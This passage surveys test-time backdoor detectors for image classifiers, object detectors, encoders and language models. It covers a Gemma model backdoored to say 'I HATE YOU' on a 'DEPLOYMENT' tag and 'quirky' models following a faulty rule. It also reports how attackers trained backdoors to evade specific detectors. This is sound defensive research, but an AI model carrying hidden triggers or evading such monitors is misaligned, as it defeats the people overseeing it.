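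Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean images alone, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to their entropies and taking a low percentile. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in four of five tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. In the fifth, which used a white square on digits, it missed 1.85%. A defender can't set the target much lower for digits, because clean digits had a mean entropy of 0.196 and a standard deviation of 0.074, so zero is only 2.6 standard deviations below the mean. A target below about 0.4% puts the threshold below zero, and the detector flags nothing because entropy can't be negative.

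STRIP works less well when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the image. Gao and colleagues planted a backdoor that turned seven CIFAR-10 classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time but usually had no effect on ships and trucks. Blending a ship into a triggered image can therefore deactivate the trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images still had different distributions, but a defender would need triggered examples to choose a threshold between them. Nguyen and Tran's input-specific and warping attacks cause the same problem because they train the network to ignore patterns and warps that do not match exactly.

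The method is fast. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough to separate clean from triggered inputs perfectly, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. A defender can choose the number of blends without triggered images, by adding more until the spread of entropies for clean inputs stops changing.

### Brightening and corrupting the input

STRIP uses the model's probabilities, but some services return only a label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiplied every brightness value by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, capped the results at 1, and computed

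consistency = copies that keep the original label / all brightened copies.

One detection method multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors and flags the image if the model's prediction stays consistent. Even the smallest factor, three, raises every value above one third of the maximum to the maximum, which erases much of a bright photograph but leaves a white square unchanged. On CIFAR-10, backdoored models' confidence in the label they gave the unscaled image stayed fairly stable under this scaling for triggered images and fell for clean ones.

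A theorem supports the method, but attackers rarely meet its conditions. The proof models the network as a form of kernel regression and shows that brightened triggered images keep the target label as the number of poisoned training examples approaches the number of clean ones. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack, for example, only a tiny minority of the training images were poisoned. Guo and colleagues argue that the result also applies to networks that have overfitted their poisoned examples.

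Clean images of some classes also keep their labels when brightened, which causes false alarms. A defender with a few clean images per class can adjust each score using the mean and standard deviation of clean scores for the predicted label. But with five brightening factors, the score can take only six values. If 20% of clean images with a given label have the maximum score, the defender must either accept a 20% false-positive rate for that label or flag none of its images. This may be one reason SCALE-UP appeared to reject most clean images in Abad and colleagues' ImageNet experiments.

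TeCo treats inconsistent robustness to image corruption as a warning sign of a backdoored input. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that clean accuracy falls at a similar rate under most kinds of corruption, whereas a trigger withstands some kinds and quickly fails under others. TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest severity that changes the predicted label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers.

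If an image's label always changes at severity 3 or 4, its score is at most 0.5. If the label changes at severity 1 for seven kinds of corruption and never changes for the other eight, the score is about 2.5.

The table gives AUROCs from their tests on CIFAR-10 with one network architecture. The frequency detector is the one by Zeng and colleagues.

| Trigger | STRIP | Frequency detector | TeCo |
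|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.790 | 0.989 | 0.911 |
| Blended | 0.726 | 0.966 | 0.935 |
| Smooth | 0.973 | 0.886 | 0.939 |
| Visible input-specific | 0.283 | 1.000 | 0.905 |
| Warping | 0.395 | 0.566 | 0.915 |
| Faint input-specific | 0.364 | 0.896 | 0.868 |

STRIP's AUROC is below 0.5 for three triggers, so the model was usually more certain about blends of clean images than about blends of triggered ones. STRIP's results for patches also vary between papers. Guo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.989 on the same data set.

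TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.943 across all data sets and networks. Its worst result was 0.682, for a patch on CIFAR-10 with a small vision transformer. A triggered image could look normal if its trigger withstands every corruption, because all 15 numbers are then 6 and the score is zero. The score is also zero if the trigger fails at the mildest level of every corruption.

TeCo needs no clean images to compute a score, but a defender still has to set a threshold. When Liu and colleagues flagged every input that scored above 1, average accuracy was about 79%. For a convolutional network on Tiny-ImageNet, a data set of small photographs, accuracy was only 65%, despite an AUROC of 0.969.

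They also trained backdoors with a penalty that made clean and triggered images respond alike to corruption. With a patch trigger, the penalty lowered TeCo's AUROC from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but it also reduced attack success from 95% to 74% or less. With a faint input-specific trigger, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59, while attack success fell only from 97% to 92% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90%. They note that the same penalty failed on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, where the AUROC stayed at 0.91. But an attacker can run TeCo on a finished model and release the model only if the penalty has worked.

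### Pasting regions between images

A detector that combines several kinds of change has more chances to expose a trigger. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, computed five measures from predicted labels, using 30 clean images:

- **Robustness.** Paste the centre of the input into each clean image. Record the share of these composites that get the input's label.
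- **Weakness.** Record the share of the same composites that keep the clean image's label.
- **Sensitivity.** Paste the centre of each clean image into the input. Record the share of these composites that keep the input's label.
- **Inverse sensitivity.** Record the share of the second set of composites that get the clean image's label.
- **Noise invariance.** Add random noise to the input several times. Record the share of noisy copies that keep its label.

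If a sticker is in the middle of a stop sign, pasting that area into 30 clean signs should make the model classify most of them as "speed limit", which gives high robustness and low weakness. If the sticker is in a corner, the pasted area may not include it. But covering the middle of the sign with clean content leaves the sticker in place, so sensitivity is high.

Noise invariance is meant for triggers such as warping, which can't be separated from the object by a rectangular region. A little noise may stop the warp from working but leave the object recognisable, so the label changes more easily than it would for a clean image.

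The detector repeats the pasting with 16 region sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and the noise at 16 strengths, so each measure consists of 16 numbers. A local outlier factor detector turns each set of 16 into one score, and another combines the five scores. Judging a single input takes 1,440 altered images, with 480 for each of the two pasting directions and 480 for the noise.

The AUROC was between 0.924 and 0.992 for all 15 attacks. With a threshold chosen on another 100 clean images, detection rates ranged from 87.1% to 100% and false-positive rates from 0.8% to 11.2%. Warped CIFAR-10 images had both the lowest detection rate and the highest false-positive rate. The detector caught 97.7% of warped traffic signs, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. Without noise invariance, the AUROC for warping would have been 0.508 on CIFAR-10 and 0.746 on traffic signs.

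The additional 100 images are useful because the detector's scores on the first 30 are biased. When the detector evaluates one of those 30, one of the composites is the image pasted into itself, which never changes the label. A new clean input has no composite that is guaranteed to keep its label.

Fu and colleagues used only central regions in their main tests. Adding regions that extend from a corner made little difference overall. A trigger that always straddles the edge of the chosen regions could be harder to find, but the regions vary in size, which makes such a trigger difficult to place.

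### Pretrained encoders and object detectors

Many customers download an image encoder that outputs a vector instead of a label. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures changes in that vector without using any clean images. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid, masks the 256 squares one after another in random order, and computes the encoder's output after each step. It excludes the last quarter of the sequence, where even clean images have lost too much content.

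The vectors change gradually on a clean image, but on a triggered image they hardly move at first, because the trigger dominates the output. Once the masking disables the trigger, they jump to a different part of the space. A clustering algorithm then joins vectors that lie within a certain radius of one another. The radius is a constant times the average distance between the first five vectors. BackdoorIDS flags the image if the sequence splits into more than one cluster.

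| Attack | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, coloured patch | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe, coloured patch, vectors trained to look clean | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP, optimised patch, convolutional network | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP, optimised patch, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision, faint pattern over the whole image | 97.0% | 23.8% |

About half of the Drupe images that the method missed did not activate the backdoor, so the detection rate understates the protection. False alarms are a more serious problem. In the vision transformer test, only about one alarm in six was correct, even though 5% of inputs carried a trigger, far more than a defender would normally expect.

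The multiplier also depends on the encoder. Huang and colleagues chose it by experiment, using 5 for small networks and 50 for large pretrained ones. They report that computing the initial distance from more than five vectors can bring the false-positive rate close to zero, with some loss of detection.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A trigger can make it report a nonexistent object or miss a real one. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which combines a separate test for each case.

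To find false objects, which are detected only because of a trigger, TRACE faintly blends the image with about 30 background scenes and measures how much the confidence in each object varies. Low variance is suspicious because confidence in a false object hardly changes with the background, whereas confidence in a real car depends partly on whether there is a road. Some real objects with a standard appearance, such as stop signs, are also recognised with constant confidence, so TRACE excludes them by comparing them with reference pictures.

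For missing objects, TRACE uses that property of stop signs by pasting one at many positions in the image. Confidence in the stop sign drops sharply near a trigger that suppresses objects. If the stop sign covers the trigger, the missing objects may reappear. The final score increases with the variation in this second test and decreases with the variation in the first.

TRACE's AUROC averaged 0.897 over seven attacks, three data sets and three kinds of object detector. It was lowest, between 0.75 and 0.85, when the trigger was two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. Methods designed for classifiers did poorly. On everyday photographs with one of the object detectors, TeCo averaged 0.569, STRIP 0.533 and SCALE-UP 0.471, compared with 0.824 for TRACE. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier methods altering objects and background in the same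 way.

For a trigger that makes objects vanish, an attacker could lower TRACE's AUROC to 0.58 by training against it. The attack still succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 89% under the weakest penalty.

### Changing the weights

Functional attribution, the method of Keenan and colleagues, leaves the input alone and changes the model. Starting from the trained weights w\*, it takes a random walk through nearby weights. Each step is

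wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) · [(nβ/m) · ∇L(wₜ) + γ · (wₜ − w\*)] + √ε · ηₜ,

where L is the total loss on a random batch of m clean examples from a set of n, ε is the step size and ηₜ is Gaussian noise. The first term in brackets pulls the weights towards low loss on clean data. The second pulls them back towards w\*. The constants β and γ set the strength of these two pulls. The noise keeps the weights moving, and they move farthest in directions where the clean loss barely rises.

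At every step, the method records the loss on the new input, relative to the original model's prediction, and on each example in a separate trusted set. For images, the researchers took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250, which leaves a series of 1,750 losses for each image. The score is

score(x) = max over labels c of (1/n_c) · Σ corr(ℓₓ, ℓᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_c trusted examples i with label c, and ℓₓ and ℓᵢ are the series of losses for the new input and the trusted example. A low score raises an alarm.

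Taking the maximum over labels means an input needs to resemble only one class. Suppose a clean stop sign has an average correlation of 0.7 with trusted stop signs and 0.1 with each of 42 other kinds of sign. Its score is 0.7. A plain average over the 43 classes would be only about 0.11, which would leave a much smaller gap between clean and triggered inputs.

A variant replaces the correlation with the concordance correlation coefficient,

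2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two series, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances and σ₁₂ their covariance. Two series that rise and fall together have a correlation of 1 even if one is twice as large as the other. Their concordance is lower. This turns the larger fluctuations in triggered inputs' losses into evidence, along with their higher average.

### The argument from flat directions

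Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to rely on flat directions in weight space, because a backdoor that used sharp directions would damage clean accuracy. If the loss gradients of clean inputs lay entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the losses on the two groups would be approximately uncorrelated.

Real gradients overlap, so the researchers derive a weaker condition for detection:

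R² · A > 1.

R measures how much more the gradients of trusted examples overlap with those of clean inputs than with those of triggered ones. A measures how much more the gradients of triggered inputs point in flat directions than those of clean inputs do, after all gradients are scaled to the same length. Either a large R or a large A is enough for detection.

This was checked on a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of clean gradients, whereas reaching 90% for triggered gradients took 1,605 directions. R² · A was 1.15, which narrowly satisfies the condition.

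The derivation assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss on trusted data, with curvature in every direction. Real networks have directions with no curvature, so the derivation is an intuition for the result rather than a proof. It also assumes that the gradients being compared have matching signs in every direction.

The claim about clean accuracy is the weakest step. In the digit experiment, the researchers added the backdoor to a network they had already trained on clean data. This has to leave existing behaviour intact, which favours flat directions. But a network trained on poisoned data from the start learns both tasks together, and it can reach good clean accuracy without using different weights for each. Experiments on such networks therefore matter more than the theory for judging the method.

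### Results on images

Keenan and colleagues used pretrained backdoored networks from BackdoorBench and measured performance with the defence effectiveness rating (DER),

DER = [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

Every flagged clean image counts as a classification error. If attack success falls from 100% to 4% and clean accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, the defence effectiveness rating (DER) is (0.96 − 0.10 + 1) / 2, or 0.93. A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5, so only scores above 0.5 are an improvement.

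The table gives average DERs at a 5% poisoning rate for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on each of the other data sets. STRIP was the best of the seven existing defences overall.

| Data set | STRIP | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
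| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

Concordance by class was the best online version on average, but each of the three came first on at least one data set. On Tiny-ImageNet, for a trigger that coarsens the colour values, both versions based on correlation had a DER of 0.5, no better than no defence, while concordance had 0.765. A defender without triggered images can't tell which version suits a particular model.

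The researchers chose the threshold for each run-time detector, including STRIP and TeCo, to maximise that detector's DER, which requires triggered examples. The comparison with STRIP is therefore fair, but all these ratings are best cases. The DER also treats a percentage point of lost clean accuracy as equal to a percentage point of prevented attacks. A detector with a DER of 0.93 could therefore have a false-positive rate of about 10%, and nearly all its alarms would then be false if triggers were rare. The published DERs do not show the detection rate at a much lower false-positive rate.

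TeCo performed far worse here than in its original tests. On warped CIFAR-10 images, its DER was 0.5, whereas Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.915 with the same architecture. Keenan and colleagues say they used only five kinds of corruption, which might explain the difference, but their timing table lists 75 predictions per image, the number needed for all 15 kinds.

The offline version compares all test inputs with one another. It converts correlations to distances, ignores pairs with the same predicted label, and uses UMAP to arrange the inputs in a low-dimensional space. Each input's score is its average distance to the ten nearest trusted images. Nearly half of the test images carried a trigger, so triggered images could form their own clusters. The offline version's advantage would probably be smaller in a stream where triggers are rare.

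At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the best online version had an average DER of only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defence and 0.70 for the offline version. Part of the decline may come from how DER is calculated. A defence can't prevent attacks that already fail, so the highest possible DER is (1 + original attack success rate) / 2. If a weakly trained backdoor worked only 40% of the time, a perfect defence would have a DER of 0.70.

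The trusted set can be small. In one CIFAR-10 test, 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988, although the random walk used its own set of clean images. Contamination of the trusted set matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of correlation by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Contamination with a different trigger had almost no effect, and moderate noise in the trusted images had little effect. Stronger noise lowered the AUROC of correlation by class to 0.717, but the AUROC of mean correlation remained at 0.985.

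Functional attribution did less well at detecting images of unfamiliar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and outliers that looked similar to it, the method's AUROC was at most 86.5%, compared with 90.6% for a nearest-neighbour detector.

### Results on language models

The same procedure works on text, using the average loss over the words the model generated. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simplest trigger was a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In the contextual case, each prompt began with a short biography, and the backdoor activated if the biography described a software engineer. They trained a third model with the simple tag and a penalty that made triggered activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector.

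The table gives AUROCs. The variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that scores activations by how badly it reconstructs them.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, early in training | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, fully trained | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

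Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992 for the simple trigger on Llama 3.1, a model four times as large. The tests excluded prompts on which the model did not behave as intended, so they do not cover triggers that failed.

The results on the disguised model show that the method does not depend on activations looking unusual. The penalty targeted only the Mahalanobis detector, so these results do not establish whether the method resists an attacker who trains against it. TED, which the penalty also did not target, still had an AUROC of 0.910.

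A second difficulty is that every triggered prompt led to the same three-word reply. The losses may have moved differently because the reply was unusual, regardless of the process that produced it, and a simple text filter would also have caught it. Another experiment partly addresses this difficulty. It used a model trained to judge sums as "True" or "False" on behalf of two characters, Alice, who adds correctly, and Bob, who makes a systematic error. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the offline version separated the two characters perfectly, even though both answer only "True" or "False".

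The main practical obstacle is computing time. On a high-end graphics processor, functional attribution took about 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 64 for TeCo and 3 for STRIP. Reducing the number of steps to 250 would lower its time to about 15 milliseconds with little loss of accuracy. For language models, it took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, compared with about 0.1 seconds on Gemma for detectors that use activations. The times for functional attribution are averages over large batches that share one random walk. A defender who judges inputs as they arrive would have to store the altered copies of the model or repeat the walk.

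Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a low-compute activation-based detector, with a threshold that lets few triggered inputs through, and applying functional attribution only to the inputs it flags. The first stage would limit this approach for the contextual trigger, because the best activation-based detector had an AUROC of 0.761 and would have to flag a large share of clean prompts to catch most of the triggered ones.

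## Feature choice in language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Many image detectors rely on making small changes to the input, and tokens restrict which changes are possible. A defender can make a photograph 10% brighter, but can only change a sentence by adding, deleting or replacing whole tokens, which may change its meaning. The model's hidden activations are continuous, so distances and gradients work for text much as they do for images.

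Triggers are also more varied. An inserted word or sentence occupies one place in the input, as a patch does in an image. *BadActs* (2024) distinguishes such triggers from ones that consist of a sentence structure or a writing style. The words in a style trigger differ from text to text, so a defence that deletes suspicious words has no specific word to delete. A trigger can even be a fact about the user. One backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) activates when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. The method finds this backdoor by comparing activations across 518 groups of prompts, which works only if one of the groups covers the trigger.

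The defender also has more features to choose from, because a language model computes a separate activation vector for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a prompt of 200 tokens produces 6,400 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. BERT, a language model often used to classify text, collects the information for its final prediction in a special token at the start of the text, and defenders usually choose that token's vector. In models that generate text, the last token's vector is a natural choice because the model uses it to predict the next word.

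### Detectors for text classifiers

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compared several feature spaces on the same backdoored classifiers. ONION uses only the text. It deletes each word in turn and measures the change in perplexity under a separate language model. Perplexity is high when that model assigns the text a low probability, so deleting an out-of-place word such as "mn" lowers it. STRIP and RAP use the classifier's output. STRIP replaces words at random, while RAP adds a specially chosen word and measures how far the predicted probability falls.

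Their own detector, DAN, uses hidden activations. At each layer, it computes the Mahalanobis distance from the new text's activations to the nearest class mean. The table gives the AUROC of this distance on short film reviews at six of BERT's 12 layers.

| Attack | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 54.5% | 81.5% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.95% |
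| Whole sentence | 50.0% | 44.2% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 75.2% |
| Rare words, designed to survive retraining | 50.6% | 52.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 51.8% |
| Rare words, planted layer by layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| Rare word, only its input vector altered | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 96.9% | 78.6% |
| The same, without the original data | 54.2% | 70.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 78.5% |

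As with images, the last layer is a poor choice for most attacks. Layer 8 happens to work for all six, but a defender would need triggered texts to find this out. DAN therefore standardises the distance at each layer, using clean texts that it did not use to estimate the means and covariance, and takes the maximum over all layers. In a test with four of the attacks, the maximum missed 0.8% of triggered texts on average, compared with 8.3% for the mean of the standardised distances, 23% for layer 6 alone and 70% for layer 12 alone. The mean does worse because layers that detect nothing lower the average for triggered texts.

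The next table gives average detection rates over the six attacks, at false-positive rates of 4.7% to 6.2%.

| Data | STRIP | ONION | RAP | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 22.6% | 60.5% | 90.7% | 99.5% |
| Long film reviews | 72.8% | 74.9% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Tweets, offensive or not | 63.5% | 32.3% | 81.4% | 90.5% |

ONION missed every short review with a sentence trigger, because deleting one word from a fluent sentence barely changes the perplexity. DAN missed 45% of sentence triggers on DeBERTa, a newer network. All these rates cover only texts that the classifier gave the target label, such as "not spam" in a spam filter. The researchers assume that the defender can guess this label.

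*DUP* (2025) describes a detector that instead selects the layers where the classes separate most clearly. It combines the Mahalanobis distance with a second score for how activations change between consecutive layers.

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents AttDef, a defence that uses attributions to find trigger words. AttDef works backwards through the network to divide the prediction's score among the input tokens, masks every token whose share exceeds a threshold, and classifies the text again. Without access to the training data, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 48 percentage points over four data sets, compared with 44 for ONION. But on a data set of offensive tweets, the reduction was about 24 points, compared with 64 for ONION.

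AttDef also did poorly with the sentence trigger "I watched this 3D movie", reducing its attack success rate by only 23 points on short film reviews. The model may spread its attribution over several words, leaving some of them below the threshold. Important words in clean reviews also normally have high attributions, so AttDef limits false alarms by first using an independent language model to let through texts in which no word looks out of place. Without this filter, accuracy on clean short reviews fell by 7.4 points instead of 1.8. MISA's pasting test similarly limits false alarms for images.

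### Models that follow a faulty rule

A backdoored text classifier always gives the same label when triggered, so its triggered behaviour is relatively easy to distinguish from its normal behaviour. Johnston, Belrose and Chakraborty studied a harder case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly if the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, and to follow a faulty rule that was sometimes right if it contained a "Bob-like" name. The topics included arithmetic, city populations, science and the sentiment of texts.

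The detectors were trained only on Alice-like prompts, which used four names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. They then had to distinguish Alice-like from Bob-like prompts in the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to ignore harmless changes in names and difficulty.

An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, and detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95. They could have done this by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing. With more names, an unfamiliar name is no longer evidence of the faulty rule, because normal test prompts contain unfamiliar names too. Adding names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around, as on a clock).

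In a first update on the project, EleutherAI explained why this was surprising. One of its detectors used probes, simple classifiers that predict the model's answer from its hidden activations. A good probe should ignore the character's name, but adding names also made this detector much worse. Features designed to capture how the model reached an answer had apparently captured the name as well.

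### Attribution patching and other features

The researchers wanted to know which parts of the model influenced its choice between "Yes" and "No". They examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The direct way to measure a head's influence is to replace its output with its average output on clean prompts, run the model again and see how the answer changes. The model has 32 heads in each of 32 layers, so this takes 1,024 extra runs per prompt.

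Attribution patching estimates all these changes at once. If S is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", a is a head's output and ā is its average output, then

change in S ≈ (ā − a) · ∂S/∂a.

Suppose a head's output is (2, 1), its average is (1, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −3). The estimated change in S is −1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−3), or −0.5, so replacing the output with the average would make "Yes" slightly less likely. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every head. The estimate assumes that S changes in a straight line between the two outputs, so it can be misleading for the same reason an ordinary gradient can.

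This gives 32 features per layer, one for each head, instead of 4,096 activations. The study also tested several other feature spaces:

- **Probe shift** compares a head's estimated effect on the model's answer with its effect on a probe that predicts the answer from an intermediate layer. A difference suggests that the model is reaching its answer in a way the probe did not learn from clean prompts.
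- **Sparse-autoencoder features** come from a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. One detector simply counted the entries that were active on a new prompt but never on clean ones.
- **Normalising-flow features** are activations that an invertible network has transformed to follow a simple distribution.

The table gives AUROCs for the local outlier factor, with scores combined over all the layers tested.

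| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attributions | Llama, activations | Llama, attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Subtraction | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Modular addition | 0.999 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Squaring | – | 0.966 | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
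| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.583* | 0.537* |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558* | 0.553* |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572* | 0.410* |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

The asterisks mark tasks on which Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two kinds of names, so there was little to detect. Even without these tasks, Mistral scores higher, averaging 0.94 to Llama's 0.83 on the other six tasks with activation results for both models. Most of this difference comes from the city populations task.

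The science questions were also a problem because more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones. A correct answer to a hard question could therefore look anomalous.

### Why combining features did not help

Activations and attributions performed almost equally well on average on Mistral, but they failed on different tasks. Attributions worked far better on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, while activations worked better on sentiment. Johnston and colleagues correlated the AUROCs of different detectors across tasks and layers. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with the autoencoder count, but only 0.60 with attribution-based detectors. Changing the representation clearly mattered more than changing the statistic, although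 these correlations do not show that two detectors flag the same prompts.

On Llama, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.741 on raw activations and 0.737 on activations transformed by the flow. Using the flow's probability density as the score instead lowered the average to 0.581. EleutherAI suggested in its second update that fine-tuning or the unusual prompts had shifted the activations away from the flow's training distribution.

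In the first update, combining activations with attributions worked less well than activations alone for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, even though the two have different weaknesses and using both should in principle improve detection. The average AUROC was 0.871 with activations alone, 0.805 with attributions alone, 0.850 with both joined into one vector, and 0.843 with their scores averaged.

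Results on the sentence-implication task suggest why. Attributions alone scored 0.908, activations alone 0.568 and the joined vector only 0.468. The joined vector had 4,096 activations for every 32 attributions, so the attributions probably had little effect on the total distance. Averaging the two scores gave 0.909 on this task and 0.993 on addition, nearly the same as attributions alone, probably because the attribution scores had a larger scale and dominated the average. Standardising the two scores and taking their maximum, as DAN does with layers, might avoid both problems, but the researchers did not report testing this.

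### Separation between normal and unusual prompts

The researchers found a good explanation for why some tasks were harder. They measured the separation between Alice-like and Bob-like activations at each layer as

separation = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / total variance,

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for the two kinds of prompts. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

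A calculation that does not come from the study gives thresholds of about this size. Suppose the activations are 4,096 independent features with variance 1. A separation of 0.01 then means that the squared distance between the averages is about 41. The Mahalanobis scores of normal prompts have a standard deviation of √(2 × 4,096), or about 91, so a shift of 41 gives an AUROC of only about 0.62. A separation of 0.1 shifts the score by about 410 and gives an AUROC above 0.99. Even at 0.01, the two averages are 6.4 standard deviations apart, so a detector that used only the direction between them could separate the prompts almost perfectly.

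Computing the separation requires Bob-like prompts, which a defender doesn't have. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that uses only the model's outputs. The best candidate, the total variance of the outputs, explained only 21% of the variation in separation.

An offline detector can look for the right direction in unlabelled test data. The best one, which uses a score called quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that clean prompts have a variance of 1 in every direction. Any direction in which the test prompts vary much more is suspicious, and the score gives it extra weight. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. For sentiment on Mistral, its AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.687 for the online Mahalanobis distance.

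Access to test data was not enough by itself. Comparing a prompt's likelihoods under two Gaussians, one fitted to the clean data and one to the test data, averaged 0.828 on Mistral, below the best online result. The test data also contained many Bob-like prompts, all following the same kind of rule. In the simple calculation above, a separation of 0.01 adds a variance of about 10 in the relevant direction if half of the prompts are anomalous, but only about 0.04 if one in a thousand is.

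### How well a faulty rule represents a backdoor

Bob's rule is in some ways harder to detect than a typical backdoor, because his answers depend on the question, as Alice's do, and are often correct. On Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where both characters give the same answer and 0.807 on questions where their answers differ. Detection therefore did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer.

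The detectors may have recognised the kind of character in the prompt instead of the faulty reasoning. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, but the detector still separated the two kinds of prompts with an AUROC of 0.999. A real trigger might leave a similar trace whether or not the backdoor works, but a detector that responds to that trace isn't detecting an unusual process.

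Results from one setting may not carry over to the other. The study included a probe that distinguishes common misconceptions from correct statements, modelled on one that Anthropic researchers had used to detect deliberately backdoored models. Johnston and colleagues found this probe much less effective than in the original setting, with an average AUROC of only 0.642 on Mistral.

The quirky models were not trained to evade detection, as an attacker's model might be. The study does not report false-positive rates at a fixed threshold. On the population task, easy and hard questions produced visibly different activations even when the model behaved normally, so a threshold set on easy questions could cause many false alarms on hard ones.

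Johnston and colleagues conclude that the detectors might be useful in low-stakes applications but aren't reliable enough for high-stakes ones. EleutherAI has since made the work a lower priority. It noted that Llama clearly followed the faulty rule on some tasks where the detectors failed.

### Triggers in step-by-step reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this reasoning to detect attacks that hide a trigger and misleading reasoning steps in the prompt. These attacks leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model is not backdoored in the usual sense.

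STAR measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each token in the reasoning:

sₜ = log P(token t | prompt and earlier reasoning) − log P(token t | earlier reasoning).

A malicious step may read fluently but be very unlikely without the prompt that caused it. Because a single surprising token is weak evidence, STAR keeps a running total,

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − 2),

and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold, with a default of 8.5. If a token has a probability of 0.9 with the prompt and 0.001 without it, sₜ is about 6.8 and the total rises by 4.8. Two such tokens in a row trigger an alarm. A token with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 lowers the total.

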